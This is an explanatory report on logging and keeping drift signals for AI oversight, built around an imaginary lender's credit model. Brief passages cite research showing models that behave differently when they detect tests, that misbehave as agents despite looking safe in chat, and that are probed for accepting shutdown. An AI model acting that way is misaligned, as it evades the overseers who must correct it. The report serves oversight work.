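# Keeping drift signals on record for AI oversight: what to log, who keeps it, and for how long

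## What a drift signal is and why it is kept

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to make or support decisions usually test a system before they approve it. The approval rests on how the system behaved in those tests, with the data, users and working habits of that time, all of which can change later. Monitoring means watching a system in use for such changes. It produces measurements, warnings and notes of what staff did about them. Engineers collect much of this material to keep a service running and have little reason to keep it once a problem has gone. A regulator, a court or a person the system harmed may need it months or years later to find out whether anyone noticed the change and what they did next.

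### A lender's scoring model

In January, an imaginary lender's risk committee approves a model that estimates each applicant's probability of defaulting on a personal loan. A loan officer sees the estimate with a recommendation (approve below 10%, refuse above it) and then decides. The committee tested the model on past applications, 90% of them from salaried workers, and the officers who tried it out overrode about 12% of its recommendations. In spring, the lender starts taking applications through a phone app. By December, 40% of applicants are self-employed, and the model's estimates are clustered much closer to 10% than they were in the tests. The officers, who have more files to get through, now override 1% of recommendations.

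Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour, use or human supervision, measured against an approved baseline. The baseline is the stored reference data or test results with which the lender compares current behaviour. In this case it is the January tests, including the rate of 12 overrides in 100, without which the lender could not tell that one override in 100 is a fall. A drift signal is any measurement or observation that suggests drift. The new distribution of estimates and the fall in overrides are both drift signals. An officer's remark in a team meeting that nobody opens the files any more would also be one.

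This is a wider use of "drift" than is usual among engineers, who mostly apply the word to data and models. *From Model Drift to Governance Drift* argues for the wider sense. It is a member's post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, and does not represent the Commission's views. Alongside drift in the model, it lists drift in human judgement, in the boundaries of use and in the division of responsibility between people and AI. It also claims that the earliest signs appear in ordinary language, in meetings and justifications, before they reach any technical metric, but it offers no data for that order. The lender's case shows why the wider sense is useful. The model is the same in December as in January, but the human check on it has almost disappeared.

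A drift signal is evidence, but it is far from enough to establish a problem. The officers may have learned that their January objections were mostly mistaken, or they may have stopped reading. The self-employed applicants may be just as predictable as the salaried ones. Nobody can settle these questions quickly because of label delay, the time between making a decision and learning whether it was right. A loan that the lender grants in June may fail the following spring, and an applicant whom it refuses never gets the chance to repay. Neither of the lender's two measurements would pick up concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers that can happen while the inputs look the same. For example, interest rates may rise, and people with the same incomes and debts as before may begin to default more often. Statisticians have several formulas for the size of a shift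 in the data, and each misses some kinds of shift.

### Logs, dashboards and alerts

A log is a record of events that the system automatically writes and time-stamps. In the lender's log, the entry for one application on 14 March holds the time, the application number, the model version, an estimate of 11.2%, the recommendation to refuse, the officer's staff number and the officer's decision. A single entry cannot show drift, which appears only when someone compares thousands of entries with the baseline.

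A dashboard is a screen that shows a current summary, such as the override rate over the last 30 days. The software recalculates the figure every night and usually overwrites the old one. In December the head of lending can see on the screen that the rate is 1%, but not when it fell below 5% or what figure her predecessor saw in August. An analyst could calculate the August rate from the log if the log still exists and the lender still counts overrides the same way, but that would not establish what the dashboard showed at the time.

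An alert is a notice sent to a person or a process when a drift signal crosses a set threshold. Suppose the lender has set the threshold at 5%, and in August the monitoring software emails the model team. The email doesn't prove that anyone on the team looked at it. Unless the lender also logs that the alert was sent, whether it was received and how the team responded, no one will be able to tell a year later whether the team ignored the alert or it never went out.

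Ordinary monitoring tools do not close this gap by themselves. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) concludes that OpenTelemetry, a common specification for data on the health of software, captures what happened in a system but does not show whether the decision process was adequate. Solozobov is proposing a rival format and has an interest in finding gaps, but the point about OpenTelemetry's purpose holds regardless of that interest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) still lists how monitoring relates to auditing as an open question in its work on deployed AI systems.

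An external record is kept where the monitored system, and ideally the team that runs it, cannot change or delete it. The lender's log, however, is in a database that belongs to the model team, which also received the August email. Even acting in good faith, the team could delete the log in a routine clear-out of old tables. That would do as much damage as a cover-up, and an investigator might be unable to tell which had happened.

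### Decision formation

Decision formation is the period from when an input arrives to when the decision takes effect, including intermediate steps and human review. At the lender it lasts a few minutes. When an application arrives, a service fetches the applicant's credit history. Other software turns the application and credit history into the model's inputs, and fills the gap when a self-employed applicant has no payslip. The model returns an estimate, and a separate program compares it with the 10% line and applies the lender's fixed rules. The officer then reads the result and decides, and the lender sends a letter.

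Several programs record these steps, often with nothing to link their records. Solozobov calls this the Fragmented Trace Problem. Machine-learning tools log the estimate, rule engines log the rules, infrastructure tools log the flow of data, and governance frameworks prescribe what to record without giving a format for it. He found that none of the more than 25 formats he examined covered all four layers. He proposes one record per decision, containing the inputs, the logic, the confidence, the authorisation and the time.

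Some drift signals are available only while the decision is being made, such as the filled gap in the income field and the number of seconds the officer had the file open. It also matters whether the August alert was still unresolved at that point, because approving a loan under an open alert is different from approving one with no warning.

An explanation rebuilt afterwards differs from one recorded at the time of the decision. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in March, and the applicant does not ask why until the following spring. By then, the model team has retrained the model, the risk committee has lowered the approval line from 10% to 8%, and the credit agency has corrected an entry in the applicant's history. An analyst who enters the March application into the present system will get an answer, and may pass it on in good faith, but it will explain what the present system decides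 rather than why the lender refused the application in March.

But if a lender archives every version of the model with its thresholds, and the input data as they stood on the day, rerunning a conventional scoring model should return the March estimate. No rerun of any system, though, will show what the officer saw on the screen. Morgan (2026) defines a stable system as one for which the organisation can reproduce the context of a decision, meaning the model version, the data sources, the policies in force, the explanation produced at the time, and the monitoring signals with whatever followed from them. The paper is conceptual and tests nothing, but Morgan does point out that reruns are harder for generative systems. Their outputs depend on prompts, retrieved documents and other circumstances of the moment, so their behaviour can change while the model stays the same.

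An automatic explanation saved at the moment of decision can still misdescribe how the model reached its estimate. Solozobov concedes that for pure machine-learning systems, his record covers the authorisation around an output but not the model's internal reasoning. Recording early gives the lender a reliable record of the circumstances of a decision, though the reasons inside the model may remain uncertain.

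The lender also makes decisions about the system itself, such as leaving the model in service after the August alert. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which concerns decisions at companies that build the most advanced AI, proposes recording such decisions before anyone acts on them. The record would identify who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand and in what terms, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. It would also name anyone who overrode a warning. The timing matters because people who write down their reasons after the first defaults already know how things turned out. Long Finance's *AI And Institutional Alzheimers*, an essay on financial institutions, adds that a recommendation is not yet a decision, and that a series of clicks on "approve" does not amount to an institution's judgement. It asks for a lasting record of what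 the institution accepted, by whose authority, and for what scope and period. The lender's December approvals barely meet that standard, since the log would show an officer's consent to each one but very little evidence of judgement.

### What an account requires

These records are worth storing only if somebody can use them to hold somebody else to account. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on the institutions of the European Union, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability Capture* (2025), by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, applies this model to algorithmic systems, as several others have done. At the lender, the actor is the company, the head of lending or an officer, and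 the scoring model is part of the conduct they have to explain. The forum may be a financial regulator, a court, the board, or an applicant who asks why the lender refused the loan.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens thinks it should, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from handing over information with no commitment. He prefers the broader word "consequences", since an ombudsman often cannot punish but may still obtain redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can report waste and leave parliament to apply pressure. Under this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. If the lender published its dashboard on its website, no particular body would have to examine it, and the lender would not have to answer to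 anyone.

Each step of the relation requires different records. To inform its regulator, the lender needs time-stamped entries that show when the override rate fell and who received the alert. To justify leaving the model in service, the lender needs a reason, which automatic logging does not produce. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive recording, in which software captures events unaided, from active recording, in which a procedure requires a person to write something down. The lender's software can passively record that an officer overrode a recommendation, but someone has to enter the reason for the override, or the model team's reason for closing an alert.

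A regulator needs detailed records to question a lender. It may ask, for example, whether overrides fell as steeply for self-employed applicants as for salaried ones, which can be worked out from individual entries but not from a monthly average. The regulator must also be able to challenge the lender's account, which is difficult if the lender holds the only copy of the evidence.

Judgement requires a standard. Olsen, quoted in the *Introduction* of a later study of accountability, includes in accountability both establishing facts and applying norms to them. For the lender, the norms include the January baseline, the 5% threshold and the purpose for which the committee approved the model. Judgement also requires an outside reference, which is information needed to judge the system but absent from its own record. The clearest example is the list of borrowers who later defaulted, which is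 kept in the repayment system and may take two years to complete.

Consequences have to fall on someone who could have acted differently. If the head of lending had no power to suspend the model, the forum should examine the committee instead, and the record has to show who held that power in August. The lender also needs the record to provide redress, because it cannot reopen the cases of people it can no longer identify.

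Recording more does not always help a forum. Chappidi and colleagues ask that information be relevant to the relationship, accurate (which includes complete and representative), proportionate, and comprehensible to those who receive it. Forty million raw log entries would not be comprehensible. They also surveyed 100 practitioners and report employee resistance to record-keeping introduced by accountability regimes. Staff adapt to what the organisation records about them. Loan officers who learn that someone is watching the override rate could overturn a few files a week to keep it at an acceptable level, which would make the rate much less useful as a drift signal.

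### Records from a system and records about it

Chappidi and colleagues divide records into those from a system and those about it. Records from a system describe how it actually worked. For the lender, these are the log entries, the estimates and the officers' actions on screen. Records about a system describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and broadly set out what should happen. They include test results, risk assessments, specifications and staff training manuals.

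Neither kind of record is enough to establish drift, because drift is a difference between the two. The December override rate comes from the system, and the January rate the lender compares it with is in the test report, a record about the system. If the lender keeps its logs but loses the test report, it can still show that overrides fell during the year, but not how far they fell from what the committee approved. Keeping documents about the system but no logs is probably the more familiar failure. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), which proposes recording each safety decision a small language model's safeguards make in use, describes model cards, the standard summary sheets on a model's behaviour and limits, as valuable static documents that do not capture individual decisions. A lender with a good model card but no log could describe its model but could not account for any of its refusals.

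Both kinds can fail to show a change of use. Suppose the lender's collections department starts using the default estimates to decide which late payers to telephone first. The model's log looks normal, and its documentation is still correct but incomplete. Erpenbach (2026) recommends that reviewers ask each time what the system is now doing and who now relies on it, and record whether its role is still the one that was approved. This is active recording about the system, and it takes a few lines per review.

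### The EU AI Act: roles and dates

Much of the law on such records comes from the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its main record-keeping duties concern high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III covers stand-alone systems for sensitive uses. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among these uses, along with employment, education and law enforcement, so the lender's model falls under Annex III.

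The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Under the definitions that accompany its *Article 12*, on automatic logs, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the lender buys its model from a software company, that company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender builds the model and runs it under its own name, it is both. Shared operation is common. In the *Accountability Capture* survey, 91% of responses listed in-house staff among those who operate the respondents' systems, and 39% listed other businesses.

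The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Act's sections on classification rules, technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The regulation's preamble cites the late arrival of technical standards and guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

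Systems already in use get further relief. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only once the system's design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a private lender's model stays the same while its applicants change and its officers stop overriding it, the design has, on the face of it, not changed. The lender could then remain outside these duties however far the system drifts from what its committee approved.

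## How drift is measured, and what the measurements miss

Even if a lender never changes its model, it can measure how much its applicants, its estimates and its loan officers' behavior have changed since January. Some of these measurements need only the lender's own log and are ready overnight. Others take a year or more because they depend on whether borrowers repay or default. The early measurements can show that something has changed, but they usually can't show whether the lender's decisions have become worse.

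### Inputs and scores

The cheapest signals come from comparing distributions. Each month, the lender's software sorts applicants into groups, or bins, by income, type of employment or estimated probability of default. It then compares the share of applicants in each bin with the January share. Banks usually condense the differences into one number, the population stability index (PSI). For each bin, the software subtracts the baseline share from the current share, then multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the current share divided by the baseline share. The PSI is the total over all bins:

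PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

The two factors are both positive when a bin's share grows and both negative when it shrinks, so their product is positive and every change adds to the total. The PSI is zero only when every share is unchanged.

Suppose the lender divides applicants into five bins by debt-to-income ratio, with 20% of the January applicants in each.

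| Debt-to-income ratio | January | June | Adds to PSI | December | Adds to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 | 5% | 0.208 |
| Low | 20% | 15% | 0.014 | 10% | 0.069 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | | | 0.135 | | 0.427 |

The customary PSI threshold is 0.2. June's 0.135 is below it, and December's 0.43 is more than twice the threshold. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) report a finer convention in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Under that convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, one from 0.1 up to 0.25 means a small change, and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. June's change would count as small.

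An investigator who later finds only the figures 0.135 and 0.43 in a monthly report cannot recompute either of them. She would need the bins, because grouping the same applicants differently changes the result. Merging the lowest four bins into one turns December's 0.43 into 0.196, just under the threshold. She would also need the baseline, because comparing December with June instead of January gives 0.084. A lender that moved its baseline forward in this way would have recorded 0.135 and then 0.084 without crossing 0.2, although by December its applicants differed by 0.43 from those in the approved tests.

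The figures also mean little without the number of applicants behind them, because random variation produces some PSI even when nothing has changed. According to *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026), the PSI with no real change approximately follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes and the degrees of freedom are the number of bins minus one. For five bins, chance alone would push the PSI above 9.49 × (1/n + 1/m) only 5% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, that limit is 0.019, and June's 0.135 is far above it. With 100 in each, the limit is 0.19, and chance would produce 0.135 or more about one time in seven. The formula is rough for samples that small, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 applicants in each.

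Very large samples cause the opposite problem for significance tests. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000 customers. Under a standard test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is 0.15%, so the change is almost certainly real. But the PSI is about 0.0001, and hardly anyone would rebuild a model over a change that small.

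The PSI is infinite when a bin is empty in one of the two periods. The lender had no phone app in January, so if it sorts applicants by channel, the app's baseline share is zero. Engineers can replace the zero with a small share, but the result then depends on the share they choose. If 40% of applicants now use the app, that bin adds 1.4 to the index with a substitute of 1%, and 3.3 with a substitute of 0.01%. Karasan and Hekimoğlu point to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays finite when a bin is empty.

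Even a well-documented PSI measures only change, which may be harmless. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new credit provider that checks everybody's credit file for marketing purposes. Every applicant then has one more enquiry on file, and a model that treats enquiries as a warning rates them all as riskier, though nobody's ability to repay has changed. Changes can also cancel out in the average estimate, when one attribute pushes estimates up and another pushes them down. An analyst who watches only that average will conclude that the applicants haven't changed.

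### The model's uncertainty

Another early signal is how sure the model appears to be. For a model that estimates a probability p, a common measure is entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when the estimate is 50% and falls towards 0 as the estimate approaches 0% or 100%. If average entropy rises after approval, the model may be meeting cases unlike those it was trained on. Tracking this requires only the model's estimates and a stored baseline.

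Entropy can easily miss what matters to a particular organisation, because it measures how close an estimate is to 50%. For a lender with an approval line at 10%, a cluster of estimates around that value makes many decisions sensitive to small errors. An estimate of 10% has an entropy of about 0.47 wherever the approval line is, so entropy doesn't reflect this sensitivity.

A model can also be confident and wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists this as the main blind spot of uncertainty measures. It cites work by Kivimäki and colleagues in which a model's confidence gave a fair estimate of its accuracy but became unreliable under severe drift, when a lender would most need it. A lender can instead run a second model alongside the first and record how often they disagree, but this costs more and fails if both models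 have the same fault, for example because both learned from loans made when interest rates were low.

### Waiting for outcomes

The most direct measurement is the error rate once outcomes are known. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 new customers whose estimated probability of default over 12 months averages 5%. If the model is accurate, about five should default. This comparison can reveal concept drift because it tests the relation between inputs and outcomes. But it needs enough cases. If customers default independently, eight or more of the 100 would default about one time in eight even if the model were perfectly accurate.

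The drawback is label delay. Solozobov puts it at 30 to 180 days for fraud, because disputes, reversed card payments and investigations take that long. For consumer credit he gives 12 to 36 months, counting up to the end of the loan. Du Pisanie and colleagues support the 12-month figure for credit. They say default usually means three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, and they check a model's estimates after 12 months. A lender's wait therefore depends partly on what it counts as an outcome. The fraud range comes only from Solozobov and is best read as an order of magnitude.

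Several well-known drift detectors track a model's running error rate and raise an alarm when it increases. They work well when the correct answers are known almost immediately. Because repayment takes time to observe, a lender that relied on one of these detectors would learn that its model had failed only the following year, after using it to make thousands more loans. Partial outcomes, such as a missed first payment, shorten the wait but reveal only the loans that go wrong quickly. Even complete repayment records cover only the applicants the lender accepted.

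### Eleven years of loans

Solozobov tested how much a lender can detect while it waits, using 1,370,742 loans that Lending Club, a US online lender, made between 2008 and 2018. He trained a simple model, a logistic regression, on the 2008 loans and left it unchanged. He then monitored each of the next ten years separately, without using any information about defaults.

Four monitors tracked drift. The first calculated the PSI of the model's scores, the second calculated the PSI of inputs such as income and credit rating, and the third measured entropy. The fourth calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the 2008 distribution of the model's confidence and the current one. Each monitor had a threshold and a weight, and a composite score added up the weights of the monitors that exceeded their thresholds, to a maximum of 1.

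Solozobov ran the monitors on the original data and on three versions that he had deliberately damaged:

- In one version he added random noise to three inputs, including annual income. The noise grew from 0.3 standard deviations in 2009 to 2 standard deviations from 2013 onwards.
- In another he added the same noise and also reversed some of the outcomes, turning defaults into repayments and repayments into defaults. The share rose from 2% to 20%.
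- In the version with pure concept drift he left the inputs alone and reversed between 3% and 25% of the outcomes.

The noise raised the PSI of the inputs by as much as 1.84 and the PSI of the scores by as much as 0.92, compared with the undamaged data for the same year. But in at least one year, the PSI of the inputs did not rise measurably. In 2013, the noise slightly reduced both entropy and the gap in confidence, so two of the four monitors showed improvement although the data had got worse.

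Solozobov created pure concept drift by reversing a quarter of the outcomes from 2013 onwards. In every year, every monitor gave the same reading as it had for the undamaged data. This was certain in advance, because the monitors use only inputs and predictions, and he had changed neither. He presents the result as a check that no outcomes had leaked into the calculation. It illustrates that these monitors cannot detect pure concept drift, but it is not independent evidence of that.

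The composite score also saturated. Lending Club's borrowers changed so much over the decade that all four monitors were over their thresholds from 2012 onwards, even with no damage to the data, so added noise could not raise the composite further. Noise affected the composite only in 2011, when it set off the score monitor a year early. The composite stayed at its maximum while the default rate rose from 16% in 2012 to 27% in 2017. The PSI of the scores did not track that rise either. It fell from 1.03 in 2013 to 0.62 in 2015, while the default rate went from 16% to 20%.

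Some of this saturation comes from the study's design. Few lenders would run a 2008 model unchanged until 2018, and Solozobov describes the exercise as a stress test. In his earlier study of online fraud, which covered only 182 days, the PSI of the inputs stayed below 0.07 without added damage. In the Lending Club paper, a single-author preprint, he tested his own software on degradation he had created. He could also compare each damaged year with an undamaged copy, which no working lender has. The study supports the modest conclusion that monitors of this kind can detect large changes in inputs, and that a lender should keep their separate readings as well as the composite.

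### Fixed tests for language models

A language model receives free text rather than structured inputs, and often no later event shows whether its answer was right. The usual method is therefore to rerun a fixed set of test prompts on a schedule and compare the results with stored ones. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend testing the whole working system, including document retrieval, and scoring each stage separately. A supplier's unannounced model update or a change in the document collection can then show up in one stage's scores even when speed and cost look normal. They also expect the method to reveal shifts in what users ask, but it cannot, because the test prompts stay the same.

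Unannounced changes appear to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints, the network addresses through which customers use a hosted model, checked hourly for more than four months. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Two hosting companies said that they could not share details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints checked daily for 23 days. One host confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Both studies detected changes, but this does not show that the answers had become worse.

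A fixed model name is weak protection against drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude model in June and August under an identifier that its supplier documents as a fixed snapshot. Between the two tests, one component of the measured bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. The researchers conclude that fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour, since the software that serves the model can also change, and that a single summary score can hide differences between components. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a starker case with GPT-4o, in which an effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers infer that the model was updated without notice, though a fault in the measuring software could also produce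 the zeros.

Tests can create apparent drift. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items repeatedly over several weeks. Every chatbot's scores differed more between days than between runs on the same day. The most likely cause was the prompt, which listed the items in a different order on different days but was identical for runs on the same day. An organisation that keeps its test scores but not the exact prompts could later mistake such a difference for a change in the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by one model passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The model may have been silently changed, as the authors suggest, or this may have been ordinary variation in its answers to the same request.

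Separating drift from ordinary variation requires measuring that variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) begins with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. Because the model hasn't changed, any difference is noise. The paper cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which versions gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

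Kaplan then created drift of known strength in two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by training them further on medical advice. The share of subtly harmful advice ranged from none to all. He tested whether the models sought resources beyond what a task needed, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests. The first two tests had 30 questions each, in six wordings, and another AI model sorted the answers. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Training on harmful advice produced a much larger shift than training on correct advice, but only in some of the tested behaviours, and a single overall score would have missed this difference.

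When the Qwen model was set to reason step by step before answering, its answers stayed indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the share of harmful advice in its training data reached 90%. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as that share grew, and so did measurements of its internal state. An organisation that runs its scheduled tests with reasoning on but turns it off in daily service to save money could therefore record a long series of passes while its customers receive different behaviour, and that record would be misleading unless it included the setting.

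These findings come from one researcher who deliberately induced drift in two small models, so they do not show how often such a shift happens in deployed models. Kaplan also acknowledges that his questions look like tests, and that some models behave differently when they detect one. He found no sign that this affected his results but could not rule it out. Chat tests can also miss misbehaviour in agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Kaplan summarises an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which extra safety training made a model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. A deployer of agents would need to rerun whole tasks, with the tools and permissions that the agent has when deployed.

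Some monitoring software already keeps results that an outsider could examine. The system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) samples an endpoint every few hours, compares the answers with a stored baseline and logs stable periods and changes. A customer can run such a monitor without the supplier's help, so a later investigator could have a second record of when the model changed.

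### What reviewers do

Override rates and review times measure how people work with the system. Darapaneni and colleagues propose giving the system's governing body a report on the share of outputs that staff review and the share they override, separate from the engineers' figures. To calculate an override rate, the lender must record the model's recommendation and the officer's decision as separate entries. If the log holds only the final decision, an officer who disagreed with the model looks the same as one who followed it.

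The fall in the lender's override rate from 12% to 1% is easy to establish. If officers were still overriding 12% of recommendations, the chance of finding no more than one override in 100 files would be about 1 in 24,000, assuming the files are independent. Judging one officer is much harder, because someone who still overrides at the old rate would have no overrides in ten files 28% of the time. A lender that compares each month only with the month before can also miss a slow decline. A drop of half a percentage point a month looks trivial, but it halves a 12% rate in a year.

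It is harder to establish what the fall means. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, a paper that draws together his earlier work, Solozobov (2026) treats shifts in override rates and decision times as possible signs that the record no longer represents how people really decide. He concedes that the record of an override cannot show whether the reviewer exercised judgement or acted only as a formality. Approvals raise the same difficulty. If a log shows that a file was open for 20 seconds, an experienced officer could have checked it quickly but adequately, or not checked it at all. Long times can also mislead, since a file left open during lunch adds an hour to the recorded review time.

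A high override rate doesn't prove good supervision either, because reviewers sometimes change correct outputs to wrong ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. To find out whether the officers' January overrides improved decisions, the lender would have to compare them with what borrowers later did, or ask experienced staff to review a sample of the same files without seeing the first decision.

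### What a record cannot settle

In the Lending Club study, reversing the outcomes did not change any reading. An attentive officer and an inattentive one can likewise leave the same log entries. According to a general proposition from Li and colleagues, if two possible runs of a system leave exactly the same record but drift occurred in only one, no monitor that reads only that record can certify both correctly.

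Suppose two possible Decembers at the lender have identical applications, estimates, recommendations and officers' clicks. In one, borrowers go on to default as often as the model estimated. In the other, a rise in interest rates makes twice as many default. A monitor that reads only the December log receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same result. The correct certificate is "no drift" in the first case and "drift" in the second, so the monitor is wrong in at least one. Adding more such monitors does not help, because they also receive identical input.

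The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs, mainly that such a pair of runs can occur. Li and colleagues say that this must be established for each deployment, and that a goal set by people outside the system does not by itself create such a pair. Their example is a coding agent told to update a particular service, which it reaches through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service and every response looks the same, the agent's record cannot show which service it changed. Authenticated information about the service's identity would remove the ambiguity. The proposition does not apply if the record already contains everything needed for the verdict, as when software can check a calculation against a full specification.

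The proof also assumes that the monitor has no other source of information about the world, and it requires certification to be right in every permitted run, with no false alarms or missed cases. Li and colleagues use "drift" to mean a departure from the goal that a responsible person or institution has authorised, which is narrower than a change from an approved baseline. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of drift only where someone can show that a matching pair of runs exists.

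Statistical monitoring remains useful because it does not have to meet that standard. It can detect that a record differs from the baseline, and an organisation can measure how often the method is right under stated conditions. If reviewers also obtain the true answers for 300 randomly chosen decisions from an outside reference and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among all the decisions was below about 1%, though they still cannot certify any decision they did not check.

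An outside reference is enough for a correct verdict only if the record and the reference together determine whether drift occurred. Moving the lender's log to an external archive would protect it from alteration but would add no information about who later defaulted. The archive can support a judgement on the December loans only if someone can match its entries to the repayment records a year or two later.

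## From an alert to a human decision

The lender cannot wait two years for repayment records before it responds to the August alert. Someone has to decide with the evidence available, and how well they decide depends largely on what the lender arranged before the alert.

### One alert, step by step

In August the monitoring software emailed the whole model team, and no single person was required to respond. Suppose the lender had prepared better. When the 30-day override rate falls to 4.9%, below the 5% threshold, the software first rules out a measurement fault, such as a new screen layout that stops the log from counting some overrides. Following the lender's rules, it then grades the alert's severity by the possible harm and the number of people exposed to it. The distance from the threshold is a poor measure of either. Weaker checking by officers affects every applicant, so this alert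 gets the second-highest of four grades.

The software notifies the deputy head of model risk by name. If she doesn't acknowledge the alert by the end of the next working day, the software sends it to her manager. Naming two people with equal responsibility can be worse than naming one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, applied a template for describing human oversight to a hiring system and found that two formally designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other.

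The deputy then breaks the override rate down by officer and by type of applicant, and asks two senior underwriters to reassess 200 recent files without seeing the model's recommendations. If they disagree with the model on about 24 files, which is the January rate of 12%, the officers have probably stopped checking. If they disagree on two or three, the officers may have good reason to override less. Neither result shows which judgment about a particular borrower is right.

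She chooses a response, gives her reasons and sets a date to check the result. The check should use a second blind sample rather than the override rate, which officers can inflate.

Gaube and colleagues describe much the same sequence as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then monitor the effect. They also separate layers of oversight. An officer can correct one odd estimate in real time, but only someone with the aggregate figures can see that overrides have dropped sharply, and a compliance officer may have to enforce a remedy. At every layer, overseers need timely information that they can notice and interpret, the authority and skill to act on it, and a feasible intervention. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried its template on four kinds of system but did not measure whether using it reduces harm.

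### Graded responses

The deputy has more choices than ignoring the alert or switching the model off.

| Response | What the lender does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Changes nothing and sets a date to look again | The signal is weak and any harm is small or easy to repair |
| Sample more cases | Has experienced staff reassess a random sample of files | More evidence could settle the matter within days |
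| Require human review | Has a second officer assess each application near the 10% line before seeing the estimate | Errors are likely in a group of cases that the lender can identify |
| Restrict use | Stops using the model for applications from the phone app | The fault seems to affect one group or purpose |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier approved version | The trouble began with an update |
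| Suspend | Stops using the model and decides by hand | The harm is serious or permanent, or nobody knows how far the fault extends |

A proportionate response depends on how severe the harm could be, whether the lender could undo it, and how confident the lender is in the signal. To weigh these, let c be the probability that the drift is harmful, H the harm that a response would prevent before better evidence arrives, and K the cost of the response. The response is worth its cost when c × H is greater than K, or equivalently when c is greater than K/H. If a month of second reviews costs €20,000 and would prevent €100,000 of harm, the lender should order them once it thinks harmful drift is more than 20% likely. If suspension costs €80,000 and would prevent the same harm, the threshold is 80%.

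H is larger when the harm is harder to reverse. A wrongly refused applicant loses little if the lender can offer the loan a week later, but one who has meanwhile borrowed elsewhere at a ruinous rate may never recover the difference. When H is very large, even a weak signal can justify immediate suspension, so the lender need not work through the table from top to bottom. The calculation is crude because money is a poor measure of some harms and legal duties can apply whatever the cost.

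The right response also depends on what has drifted. Rolling back the model would not help the lender, because only its applicants and officers have changed. More human review would not help either if the extra reviewers also approved files without reading them, which is why the second officer in the table assesses the application before seeing the estimate.

A restriction can be narrow. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects a single report, a governance committee limits the AI tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. The hospital can keep using the tool where it has found no fault.

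### What the EU AI Act requires

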